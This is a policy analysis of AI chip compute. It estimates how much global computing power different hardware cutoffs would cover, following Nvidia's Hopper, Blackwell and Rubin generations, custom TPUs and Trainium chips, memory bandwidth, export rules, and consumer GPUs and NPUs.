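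Two things sped it up. Blackwell became the main source of Nvidia's new computing power in early 2025, a little over two years after the H100's first shipments, while Volta and Ampere had each had around three years before a successor took over. Nvidia's total was also growing faster. It multiplied by 2.27 in the first nine months of 2025, a pace of about 3 times a year. If Hopper sales had stopped completely at the end of 2024, when its share was 82%, the dilution formula used for Volta would give

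ln(2 × 0.82) ÷ ln(3) = 0.45 years

or a crossing in mid-June. The actual date was about six weeks later because Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips, including 684,000 H100s and H200s in those nine months.

By the third quarter, Blackwell chips had almost completely replaced the H100 and H200 in new supply. The B300 alone provided 58% of Nvidia's new computing power, and the H100 and H200 together provided 5%. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the H100 had dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

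This handover doesn't change the coverage of a fixed cutoff at or below the H100's speed, since both generations meet or exceed it. But if a cutoff had been set just above the H100 in 2023 to exempt existing chips, its coverage would have risen from zero at the end of that year to 43% by late October 2025.

### Has the pattern lasted?

To test whether computing power stays concentrated in the fastest chips, it is reasonable to use either a fixed cutoff or one that rises whenever a faster generation ships. This table uses both for the three most recent dates, with the corrected Trainium2 count. For the moving cutoffs, the B200 counts as the flagship from the end of 2024.

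| Cutoff | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 H100e | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| Fixed at 0.3 H100e | 87% | 88% | 95% |
| At the flagship tier | 66% | 8% | 39% |
| At 30% of the flagship's speed | 87% | 74% | 84% |

The share of computing power at or above a fixed cutoff of one H100e looks steady, though it may have risen more since 2023 than it appears, because the 2023 figure leaves out several makers and the true share could be as low as 51%. The share isn't guaranteed to stay steady, and the mix of chips at or above the cutoff has changed. At the end of 2023, H100-speed Hopper chips were the only ones in that group. By late 2025 they made up 37% of its computing power, and Blackwell made up 54%.

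The share of the world's computing power covered by a cutoff of 1.0 didn't rise in 2025, because computing power from chips just below the cutoff grew about as fast as that from chips above it. The TPU v6e went from 3% of the world's computing power to 12% in ten months, and Trainium2 from 3% to 5%. A fixed cutoff should normally cover more over time as fast chips replace slow ones, and lower cutoffs that include these chips did. The share covered at 0.5 rose from 77% to 90%.

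The 69% depends heavily on the design of one Google chip, the v6e. If it had been 8% faster, a cutoff of 1.0 would have covered 81% of computing power, and nine-tenths of the computing power added in the third quarter. A fixed cutoff would probably give more predictable coverage if it were set below the mass-produced custom chips, because a small change in one design then couldn't move the covered share by twelve points.

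If the cutoff is set at the flagship's speed, the share of computing power that meets it drops almost to zero when a new generation arrives, then climbs back as that generation ships. The drop to 8% at the end of 2024 therefore shows only that Blackwell was new, not that computing power had suddenly spread out. Comparing generations at the same age avoids this problem. In the older Nvidia series, Ampere and Hopper each held 49% of Nvidia's computing power a year after they first appeared. In the newer table, Blackwell held 56% by late October 2025, about a year after its first shipments.

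By this test, Nvidia's pattern has held across three generations and may have strengthened. The comparison mixes two data sets. The newer one leaves out chips from before 2022, but adding them would lower Blackwell's share by only about one percentage point.

The pattern is weaker when all chipmakers are counted. In late October 2025, Blackwell chips made up 56% of Nvidia's computing power, and Nvidia had 66% of the tracked total, so Blackwell's share of that total was 37%. Including Google's and AMD's newest chips raises the flagship tier's share to only 39%, because most of the other makers' chips were slower than a Blackwell. A similar figure for the A100's first year would be hard to calculate because nobody has published comparable shipment counts for Google's TPUs from 2021.

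Tying the cutoff to a fraction of the flagship's speed gives steadier coverage than tying it to the flagship itself. At 30%, coverage was 87%, 74% and 84% on the three dates. The exact fraction can still matter. An A100 has 31.5% of an H100's speed, so a cutoff of one-third would have excluded it in 2023 and reduced coverage from 87% to 67%. At the two later dates, the same change would have reduced coverage by less than three percentage points.

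## 2026: Rubin, custom chips and measures other than FLOP/s

Nvidia began selling Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, between August and October 2026. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognized no Rubin revenue by the end of its July quarter. Rubin brought in $20 billion the next quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That was about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported. The largest cloud companies put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken, according to the analyst Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

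Rubin's share of new computing power was much higher than 19%. Nvidia rates the chip at about 17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 8.8 H100e, 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell. Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so estimating units requires assuming a price. If each Rubin brought in $50,000 to $80,000, compared with about $43,000 for a B300, Nvidia sold 250,000 to 400,000 of them, totaling 2.2 to 3.5 million H100e.

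The rest of the data-center revenue was $87.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that compute has made up 80–85% of such revenue in recent years, with networking the remainder. If compute's share was 82% and the chips sold at the B300's price, Nvidia shipped about 1.6 million other chips, mostly Blackwells, with a combined computing power of 4.1 million H100e. Rubin therefore supplied between a third and just under half of Nvidia's new computing power in its first quarter on sale.

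In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) forecast that Blackwell would make up 71% of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026, Rubin 22% and Hopper 7%. The firm had previously expected 61% for Blackwell, 29% for Rubin and 10% for Hopper. It lowered Rubin's share because of delays with the chip's memory, networking, power and cooling. These percentages are shares of the number of chips shipped. When the chips are weighted by speed, Rubin makes up 51% of the forecast computing power, Blackwell 47% and Hopper 2%.

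Even 22% now looks high for Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end chip shipments in 2026. Nvidia probably shipped at least five million high-end chips that year, and 22% of five million is 1.1 million. Nvidia had sold at most 400,000 Rubin chips by late October, so it would have had to sell at least another 700,000 in about two months.

### Custom chips and the flagship tier

Google's new TPUs caught up with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, as Nvidia moved on to Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice the second quarter's total. The average rose from about 2.1 H100e per chip to 2.5, close to Blackwell's 2.53. A year earlier, most new TPUs were v6e chips, at 0.93 H100e each.

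The average for the third quarter is slightly above the TPU v7's 2.33 H100e. Epoch may have rounded up from 1.9 million, or the shipments may have included a faster chip. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of Google's TPU 8i that quarter, and its chief executive called the chip's performance comparable to Rubin's or better. If that were true of peak 8-bit speed, about 20,000 TPU 8i chips would be enough to raise the average from 2.33 to 2.5. The comparison more likely refers to running finished models, which is what the 8i is designed for.

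This table gives the makers' own ratings for the newest chips, with the TPU v7 for comparison. TPP is the 8-bit rate multiplied by eight.

| Chip | 8-bit rate (trillions) | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | 20,000 | 10.1 | 160,000 | 19.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 | 140,000 | 22 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 36,900 | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 1.27 | 20,200 | 4.9 |
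| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.51 | 8,000 | 1.6 |

Only AMD's chip matches Rubin. A TPU v7 has about a quarter of Rubin's speed and a Trainium3 about a seventh. Custom chips have passed the fixed cutoffs that they missed in 2025, but most remain below the flagship tier. Trainium3 fills the gap in the curve between the H100 and AMD's MI300X, so raising a cutoff from 1.1 to 1.3 H100e would exclude every Trainium3.

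Huawei's new chip is further behind, and the company's installed capacity is also modest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

By the rough estimate above, TPUs supplied between a quarter and a third as much new computing power as Nvidia's chips. The ratio was about the same in late 2025. It may rise, because Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion in a single quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That revenue also includes networking chips and other customers' accelerators.

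Much larger orders are due from 2027. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom's chief executive describes an agreement to give Anthropic access to another five gigawatts of TPUs beginning that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's existing fleet at about 1,000 H100e per megawatt. At that efficiency, five gigawatts of TPUs would provide about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and newer chips would provide more.

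OpenAI has also ordered heavily from Nvidia's competitors. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a technology investment firm, counts 26 gigawatts of contracts, including 6 for AMD's MI450 series and 10 for custom chips from Broadcom. Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and Broadcom has committed to deploy only 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027. Whether these orders raise or lower coverage will depend on the speed of OpenAI's custom chip, because AMD's chips will exceed any cutoff up to Rubin's level.

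### The curve in late October 2026

Epoch AI finds that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Epoch suggests any apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Rubin.

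This growth rate implies a stock of roughly 45 million H100e by October 25, 2026. Makers shipped about 13 million H100e in 2025. At 2.5 times that, they would ship 33 million in 2026, about 25 million of it by October 25, on top of the 20 million from earlier years. The estimate for Nvidia supports this total. Nvidia's chips and the TPUs together come to between 8 and 10 million H100e for one quarter, before adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei, while the growth trend gives roughly 10 million for all makers.

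The share of new computing power that comes from chips above each cutoff is harder to project. In the third quarter of 2025, the flagship tier of that time supplied 67% of new computing power and the TPU v6e another 18%. If every v6e had been a v7 instead, chips at or above 2.0 H100e would have supplied at least 85%. For 2026 as a whole, the table uses an assumed range of 75% to 88%, since Google was probably still receiving some v6e chips early in the year. The assumed range is 83% to 93% for a cutoff of 1.0, depending partly on how quickly Amazon switched to Trainium3, and 97% to 99% for a cutoff of 0.3.

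| Cutoff (H100e) | End of 2025 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 5–8% |
| 2.0 | 44% | 61–68% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 78–83% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 96–97% |

These figures are projections, not sums of shipment counts, and Epoch updated its sales database on November 24, 2026. The direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures. Coverage at the 1.0 cutoff had stayed near 70% but began to rise once Google's main chip moved above that cutoff.

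The new flagship tier held 5–8% of the stock in its first months, much like Blackwell's 8% at the end of 2024. A cutoff at 30% of the flagship's speed had covered between 74% and 87% of computing power at the earlier dates examined, but with Rubin as the flagship it would have covered only 5–8%, because 30% of Rubin's speed is 2.65 H100e, just above Blackwell's 2.53. A cutoff at 25% would still have included Blackwell and the TPU v7 and covered more than 60%. According to Kerravala, Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and another generation, Feynman, for 2028. Regulators who tie a cutoff to the flagship would therefore have to recheck it about once a year.

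Counts of known clusters give Hopper a much larger share of the stock than shipment estimates do. By July 2026, Air Street Press had found about 461,000 Hopper GPUs in operation but only 120,000 Blackwells. Measured in H100e, Hopper would then have about 60% of the computing power in Nvidia's chips, although Blackwell had overtaken it in Epoch AI's shipment estimates a year earlier. Installation time can't explain the difference, because Epoch assumes that chips start operating half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. The cluster counts include about a tenth of the Hopper chips in Epoch's table and less than 5% of the Blackwells. Operators evidently disclose new clusters late or not at all, so these counts are a poor basis for a coverage curve.

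### The January 2026 export rule

The January 2026 rule sets a TPP limit of 21,000, or about 1.33 H100e, for case-by-case review of exports to China. Chips too fast to qualify held about 44% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 and are projected to hold 61–68% in late October 2026.

The rule also sets a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which divides the chips in Epoch's table in the same way. Blackwell, the TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 series exceed it, while Nvidia's H200, at 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X, at 6,000, are below it. Trainium3 would also qualify on both measures, although Amazon uses the chip in its own data centers.

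The bandwidth limit therefore doesn't exclude any more of the chips in the table, but it restricts what a maker could design next. Without it, Nvidia could build a chip with a Blackwell's memory, at 8,000 gigabytes per second, and half a Blackwell's arithmetic speed, and still keep the TPP under 21,000. That chip would be well suited to running trained models, as the H20 was.

The rule has had little visible effect on Nvidia's sales so far. TrendForce cut its forecast for Hopper partly because H200 deliveries depended on policy in both countries. In its outlook for the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

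### Ranking chips by memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from the high-speed memory beside it. It often limits how fast a language model can write, because the chip has to read the model's active weights for every new token (a word or part of a word). An upper bound for one user is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give the example of eight B200s, which have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second (TB/s). The model GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes of weights per token in a 4-bit format, so bandwidth limits the eight chips to 64,000 ÷ 21, or just over 3,000 tokens per second. The limit would be about 1,280 for eight H100s, at 3.35 TB/s each, and about 1,520 for eight H20s, at 4.0 TB/s each, although an H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

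That advantage disappears when a server handles many users at once. The chip can read each weight once and use it to compute every user's next token, so additional users add arithmetic but no weight reading. With 8-bit weights, every byte read allows two operations per user. An H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte (296 ÷ 4.0), so 37 users fully occupy its arithmetic units. An H100 can perform 591 and needs about 295 users. By this calculation, the H20 is faster with up to about 44 users, and the H100 is faster beyond that, eventually by a factor of 6.7. The calculation leaves out each conversation's stored context, which the chip must also read. Including it would favor the H20.

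The next table applies datasheet bandwidths to the shipments in Epoch's January table, with the corrected count of 1.4 million Trainium2s. Epoch's table merges the H100 with the H200, which has more bandwidth, so the calculation assumes that two-thirds of their combined shipments since July 2024 were H200s.

| Chips | TB/s per chip | Share of computing power | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
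| Nvidia B200 and B300, AMD MI355X | 8.0 | 37% | 31% |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 3.35–4.8 | 26% | 26% |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | 1% | 9% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.9 | 5% | 6% |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.6 | 12% | 6% |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 5.3–6.0 | 4% | 5% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 3% | 3% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.6–2.0 | 2% | 3% |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.8 | 3% | 3% |
| Google TPU v5p | 2.8 | 2% | 3% |
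| All others | | 5% | 6% |

The H20 accounts for just over 1% of the computing power but 9% of the memory bandwidth. Its bandwidth share stays between 8.9% and 9.4% whether none or all of those later Hopper chips were H200s. The TPU v6e has a smaller share of bandwidth than of computing power because it has far more arithmetic speed for its bandwidth than the other chips, at about 1,120 operations per byte, compared with about 590 for the H100 and 630 for the B200.

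The effect is strongest in China. Five chips in the table were made for that market: the H20, the A800, the H800 and Huawei's two Ascends. The H20 accounts for about a fifth of their combined computing power but roughly 60% of their bandwidth. An estimate of China's capacity to run AI models that relies on H100e alone could therefore be much too low.

Chips that reach 4,800 TPP have 95% of the computing power in the January table but only about 86% of the bandwidth. Most of the remaining bandwidth is in H20s. The difference is smaller for chips that reach 1.0 H100e, which have 69% of the computing power and 63% of the bandwidth.

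### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Like bandwidth, memory capacity limits inference. The model's weights and every user's stored context have to fit in memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits. Eight H200s can hold all of it, but eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, so their operator must compress the model or split it across servers.

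Wing also reports that the H200 runs a smaller Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200's bandwidth is only 1.43 times the H100's, so part of the gain probably comes from its larger memory, which lets it serve more users at once. The 1.9 figure is a best case, but it shows how much two chips with the same H100e value can differ.

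AI agents make greater demands on memory because they work through long tasks and keep returning to the same accumulated text. A server saves intermediate results for that text in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move some of the cache to slower memory or disks. The servers also have to pass cached data between chips efficiently. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that a system running agents can run out of memory capacity, which leaves both its arithmetic units and its memory bandwidth underused. The paper predicts that links between chips will become the next bottleneck once designers ease the memory limits.

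In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index to capture these limits. The index compares chips for inference using memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch combines the index with its chip sales data and estimates that total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agentic capacity per H100e therefore rose by about 77%.

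Memory bandwidth alone can't explain this rise. A B300 has about 3.2 TB/s per H100e, slightly less than an H100 and a third less than an H200. Its memory capacity per H100e is also lower than the H200's. For Nvidia's chips, much of the gain probably came from links between GPUs, because most Blackwells work in racks of 72 closely connected GPUs, while most Hopper servers connect eight. Google's chips also gained memory bandwidth per H100e, which is about 80% higher in the TPU v7 than in the v6e.

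A benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis also suggests that the whole system matters. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while keeping each one fast enough. The news site Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for a rack of 72 B300s, roughly 20 times the H200's result. An eight-chip system with AMD's MI355X ran 3,551. The MI355X has the same H100e value and memory bandwidth as the B300, so neither measure explains the 26-fold gap.

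Hardware doesn't explain all of that gap either. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system without a submission from AMD, and the MI355X scored below the much slower H200. Better software could probably raise its score considerably. The 20-fold lead over the H200 is also far larger than the growth in Epoch's index suggests, and a different workload or speed target could change it. A legal cutoff based on such scores would be hard to apply, since a software update could move a chip across it.

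### Which chips FLOP/s undercounts

A FLOP/s cutoff undercounts the H20 most clearly, and it doesn't reflect the H200's better memory. A Blackwell in a 72-GPU rack also counts almost the same as one in an eight-GPU server, although the first can be far more useful for running agents. Some specialized inference chips would be even harder to classify, such as Nvidia's LPUs, which use technology that Nvidia licensed from the chip designer Groq in December 2025. TrendForce expects demand for several hundred thousand LPUs in 2026 and reports a target of twice as many in 2027.

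Groq's first LPU performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.38 H100e, but reads its on-chip memory at 80 TB/s, ten times a B200's bandwidth. At those ratings, 400,000 LPUs would add only about 0.5% to the computing power shipped in 2026, but they would have half as much bandwidth as all the chips in Epoch's January table combined. The bandwidth comparison greatly overstates their usefulness, because each LPU has only 230 megabytes of this memory, and holding a large model takes thousands of LPUs. Bandwidth alone can be as misleading as FLOP/s alone.

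For training, FLOP/s is still the better single measure. A chip in training processes thousands of tokens together, so it reuses each weight many times after reading it. With 4,000 tokens and 8-bit weights, it performs about 8,000 operations per byte of weights, far more than the 1,120 at which even a TPU v6e becomes limited by arithmetic. The H20's extra bandwidth therefore helps little, and its low arithmetic speed makes it several times slower than an H100. Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful metric for AI chips in general, but notes that real performance can differ from the datasheet.

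The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts is inference, so memory matters there too. Large training runs also depend on fast links between chips, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

A rule meant to cover both training and inference could apply to any chip that reaches either of two cutoffs. Cutoffs of 4,800 TPP and 4 TB/s of bandwidth would cover about 96% of the computing power and 95% of the bandwidth in the January table. This would require tracking 1.5 million more chips than the TPP cutoff alone, all of them H20s.

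## Gaming cards, PCs and phones: the chips the estimates leave out

The coverage figures so far describe dedicated accelerators. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Nvidia sells for self-driving cars and its gaming GPUs, although it notes that some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs. Many new PCs and phones can also run small AI models. Each of these chips is slow next to an H100, but people buy hundreds of millions of them. The consumer chips sold in 2025 had roughly the same combined peak computing power as all the accelerators sold that year, but very little of the consumer chips' power could ever be used on a single task.

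### A year of graphics cards

Nvidia advertises its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. For the RTX 50 series, launched in 2025, the figure is the rate for 4-bit arithmetic on sparse matrices, so dividing it by four gives the dense 8-bit rate. For the RTX 5090, 3,352 AI TOPS becomes 838 TOPS, or 0.42 H100e. The table gives the results for four cards of that series and for the RTX 4090, the top card of 2022.

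| Card | 8-bit rate (trillions) | H100e | TPP | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 0.42 | 6,700 | 32 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 0.33 | 5,300 | 24 |
| RTX 5080 | 450 | 0.23 | 3,600 | 16 |
| RTX 5070 | 247 | 0.12 | 2,000 | 12 |
| RTX 5060 | 154 | 0.08 | 1,200 | 8 |

On paper, 100 RTX 4090s therefore match 33 H100s.

The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research puts 2025 shipments of graphics cards for desktop PCs at 44.8 million (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Nvidia had a 90% share in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*.

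These counts don't show how many of each model sold, so the average speed has to be assumed. If 50% of the cards matched the RTX 5060 in speed, 40% the RTX 5070, 7% the RTX 5080 and 3% the RTX 5090, the average would be 0.12 H100e and the year's cards would total 5.4 million H100e. If every card matched the RTX 5060, the total would be 3.6 million. An average of 0.15 would bring the total to 6.7 million, but it would require a much larger share of fast cards.

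Laptops add somewhat less than desktop cards. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that about 20 million separate graphics chips shipped for desktops and laptops in the second quarter of 2026, 14.1% more than a year earlier. That implies 17.5 million in the second quarter of 2025, or 70 million a year at the same pace. Subtracting the desktop cards leaves about 25 million for laptops. Laptop versions run slower to save power, and at 0.05 to 0.10 H100e each, they add 1.3 to 2.5 million H100e.

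Gaming chips therefore come to about 7 million H100e for 2025, with a range of 5 to 9 million. Makers shipped about 13.2 million H100e of accelerators that year, so including gaming chips would increase the total by a little over half.

Workstation cards, which engineers and film studios use, could raise the figure a little. Nvidia's fastest, the RTX PRO 6000, is rated at about 0.5 H100e, so a million cards of that class would add about half a million H100e.

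Gaming chips make up a larger share of the computing power in use than of the computing power sold each year, because their sales have hardly grown and older cards make up more of what people own. If owners keep their cards for five years, and the cards sold in each year from 2021 to 2024 added half as much computing power as those sold in 2025, gaming chips in use at the end of 2025 totaled about 21 million H100e, slightly more than the 19.9 million in accelerators.

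Accelerators are quickly outpacing gaming cards. At the growth rate Epoch estimates, makers will ship about 33 million H100e of accelerators in 2026, while gaming chips will probably add around 8 million, or a quarter as much. Desktop card shipments fell 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026, to 11.2 million, although they had grown by an average of 13.6% in the third quarters of the past ten years. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, attributes the fall to AI data centers, which have absorbed so much of the world's memory production that cards and whole PCs cost more. Some gamers had also bought early to avoid the price rises.

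Peddie forecasts 33.6 million desktop cards for 2028, which would total about 7 million H100e even if the average card gets 20% faster every year. Accelerator shipments would reach about 74 million H100e by then if their growth slowed to 1.5 times a year.

### Neural processors in PCs and phones

Newer PC and phone processors include a neural processing unit (NPU), a small block of circuits for running AI models using little electricity. Microsoft requires PCs with its Copilot+ label to have an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second, or 0.02 H100e at 8 bits.

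Tom's Hardware cites a count of 75.5 million PC graphics chips of all kinds for the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 20 million were separate chips and about 55 million were built into PC processors, which is 220 million built-in chips a year at that rate. If a quarter of those processors had an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations per second, they would add 1.1 million H100e. For 2025, a plausible share is perhaps a tenth to a half, which would add 0.4 to 2.2 million H100e.

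Phones matter more and are harder to estimate. People buy roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and Apple rates the NPU in its recent iPhones at 35 trillion operations per second, which is 0.0177 H100e. Most cheap phones have far less. If a third of the phones sold in a year reach Apple's figure, they add up to 7.1 million H100e, ignoring the rest. The total would be 3.5 million if the share were a sixth, or 10.6 million if it were half. These shares are guesses, so the phone row in the next table is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

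| Chips shipped in 2025 | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 44.8 million | 0.12 | 5.4 million | 3.6–6.7 million |
| Laptop graphics chips | 25 million | 0.07 | 1.8 million | 1.3–2.5 million |
| PC neural processors | 55 million | 0.02 | 1.1 million | 0.4–2.2 million |
| Phone neural processors | 400 million | 0.0177 | 7.1 million | 3.5–10.6 million |
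| All consumer chips | | | 15.4 million | 9–22 million |
| Accelerators | | | 13.2 million | |

Chips at least as fast as an H100 supplied about 9.5 million of the 13.2 million H100e of accelerators, or 72%. Adding gaming chips to the total lowers that share to 47%, and adding PCs and phones as well lowers it to 33%, with a range of 27% to 43%. A cutoff of 1.0 H100e therefore covers about 70% of AI computing power only if the total is limited to data-center hardware. When all these devices are counted, the cutoff misses two-thirds of the world's new 8-bit computing power, an accurate figure that could be used to make the rule look weak.

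### Peak speed and usable computing power

That two-thirds figure would be misleading for almost any policy purpose. A phone, for example, can't take part in a large training run.

The rating overstates gaming cards' performance in training. Nvidia's gaming cards reach their full 8-bit floating-point rate only when they add up the products at low precision. Training usually requires 32-bit precision for this step, which halves their rate but doesn't slow an H100. For training, the 7 million H100e of gaming chips would therefore count as about 3.6 million.

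An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but the RTX 5090 is also much slower, so the two have nearly the same memory per H100e. The RTX 5060 has even more per H100e. The problem is that each gaming card can hold only a small part of a large model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 1,053 gigabytes, which would fit in 14 H100s or 33 RTX 5090s. It would take 132 RTX 5060s, which would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every word the model generates.

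The links between chips set the real limit. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to its neighbors over Nvidia's own links, while an RTX 5090 has to use an ordinary PC slot at 64 gigabytes per second. Between two homes, the connection is slower still. A model with 7 billion parameters produces 14 gigabytes of corrections in each training step at 16 bits. The time to send them once is

14 ÷ 450 = 0.03 seconds between H100s

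14 ÷ 64 = 0.2 seconds between RTX 5090s in one PC

14 ÷ 0.0125 = 1,120 seconds, or 19 minutes, over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second

Researchers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before sharing anything, and by compressing what it shares. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, this way on up to 14 groups of eight H100s across three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. But those were data-center chips with fast links inside each group. Projects using volunteers' own hardware have been much smaller. In 2021, 40 people jointly trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model with about 18 million parameters, partly on free cloud GPUs.

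Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that this will change much. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building verification features into AI chips, they say they think it is unlikely ever to be feasible to train models that are very powerful, relative to the best of their time, across large numbers of home computers. INTELLECT-1 is consistent with that view, since it was far from the frontier when it appeared, but it does show that slow connections between computers limit training less than they once did.

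Data-center chips also use less electricity for the same computing power. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, or about 1,360 watts per H100e, compared with 700 watts for an H100 and about 470 watts per H100e for a Blackwell chip. Running a large number of gaming cards would therefore cost two to three times as much in electricity as running recent accelerators with the same computing power, not counting the extra motherboards and cooling.

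### Gathering cards in one place

A buyer could avoid the slow home connections by collecting gaming cards in a warehouse. This is tempting because the cards are cheap for their computing power. At its list price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 costs about $4,700 per H100e, compared with about $25,000 for an H100.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank IAPS that predates GPT-5's release, examines what China could do with gaming cards. It finds that high-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Chinese actors were probably already using them for small and moderate AI workloads. News reports described workshops that added memory to the cards or rebuilt them for server racks, and resellers who stockpiled them.

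IAPS simulated three scenarios through 2035. With legal imports and no major policy change, a well-funded effort could build up hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The third scenario assumes massive investment and is an upper bound, because IAPS thinks imports on that scale would provoke new controls.

IAPS estimated that a data-center GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. The H100's 8-bit rating is also about three times the RTX 4090's, so peak speed may be a fair guide to actual training speed once the cards are in one building and engineers have put in a lot of work. Nvidia's driver license forbids data-center use of many gaming cards, which also fit poorly in standard server racks and have limited support. IAPS considered these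 obstacles manageable for a determined buyer.

By these ratings, a million RTX 4090s would amount to 330,000 H100e. IAPS judged that this stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the computing power it then expected GPT-5 to use. That would have been a serious capability in 2024, but by the end of 2025 Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic alone held about 700,000 H100e, more than twice as much. IAPS also expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, so the incentive to build one depends mainly on how well Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers do.

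### The argument for exempting consumer chips

The US export rule already treats gaming cards less strictly. The government can grant an exception even to those above the 4,800 TPP cutoff, because Nvidia doesn't design or market them for data centers. The cutoff has still shaped products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 D for China is rated at 2,375 AI TOPS, or a TPP of 4,750, which is 1% below the cutoff. The H20 was similarly close to its own threshold.

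IAPS recommends keeping the distinction between consumer and data-center chips for now. It would prefer a purely technical test but knows of none that chip designers couldn't work around. It also suggests denying the consumer exception to blacklisted companies and to any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion for a future international agreement, arguing that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable. They cite the October 2023 export rule as evidence, saying it covered the relevant chips well enough that smuggling replaced legal workarounds. This seems too generous to the rule, since Nvidia legally sold about 1.5 million H20s under it.

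Aarne and Petrie's case for exempting gaming cards depends on governments making reasonable efforts to keep the cards from being useful in large clusters and stopping anyone from stockpiling them. To make the cards less useful in clusters, they suggest a small tax on fast networking or on the ability to run arbitrary software, which would encourage makers to sell locked-down devices like today's game consoles. To prevent stockpiling, inspectors could ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers.

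They also argue that there are probably too few gaming cards for a successful stockpile, and that buying a large fraction of them would be conspicuous. This holds at the frontier, where matching the 700,000 H100e on Amazon's campuses would take about 1.65 million RTX 5090s, more than the 1.3 million that the earlier sales mix implies for all of 2025. The argument is much weaker for smaller clusters, since 12,000 RTX 5090s, around 1% of a year's sales, would provide about 5,000 H100e.

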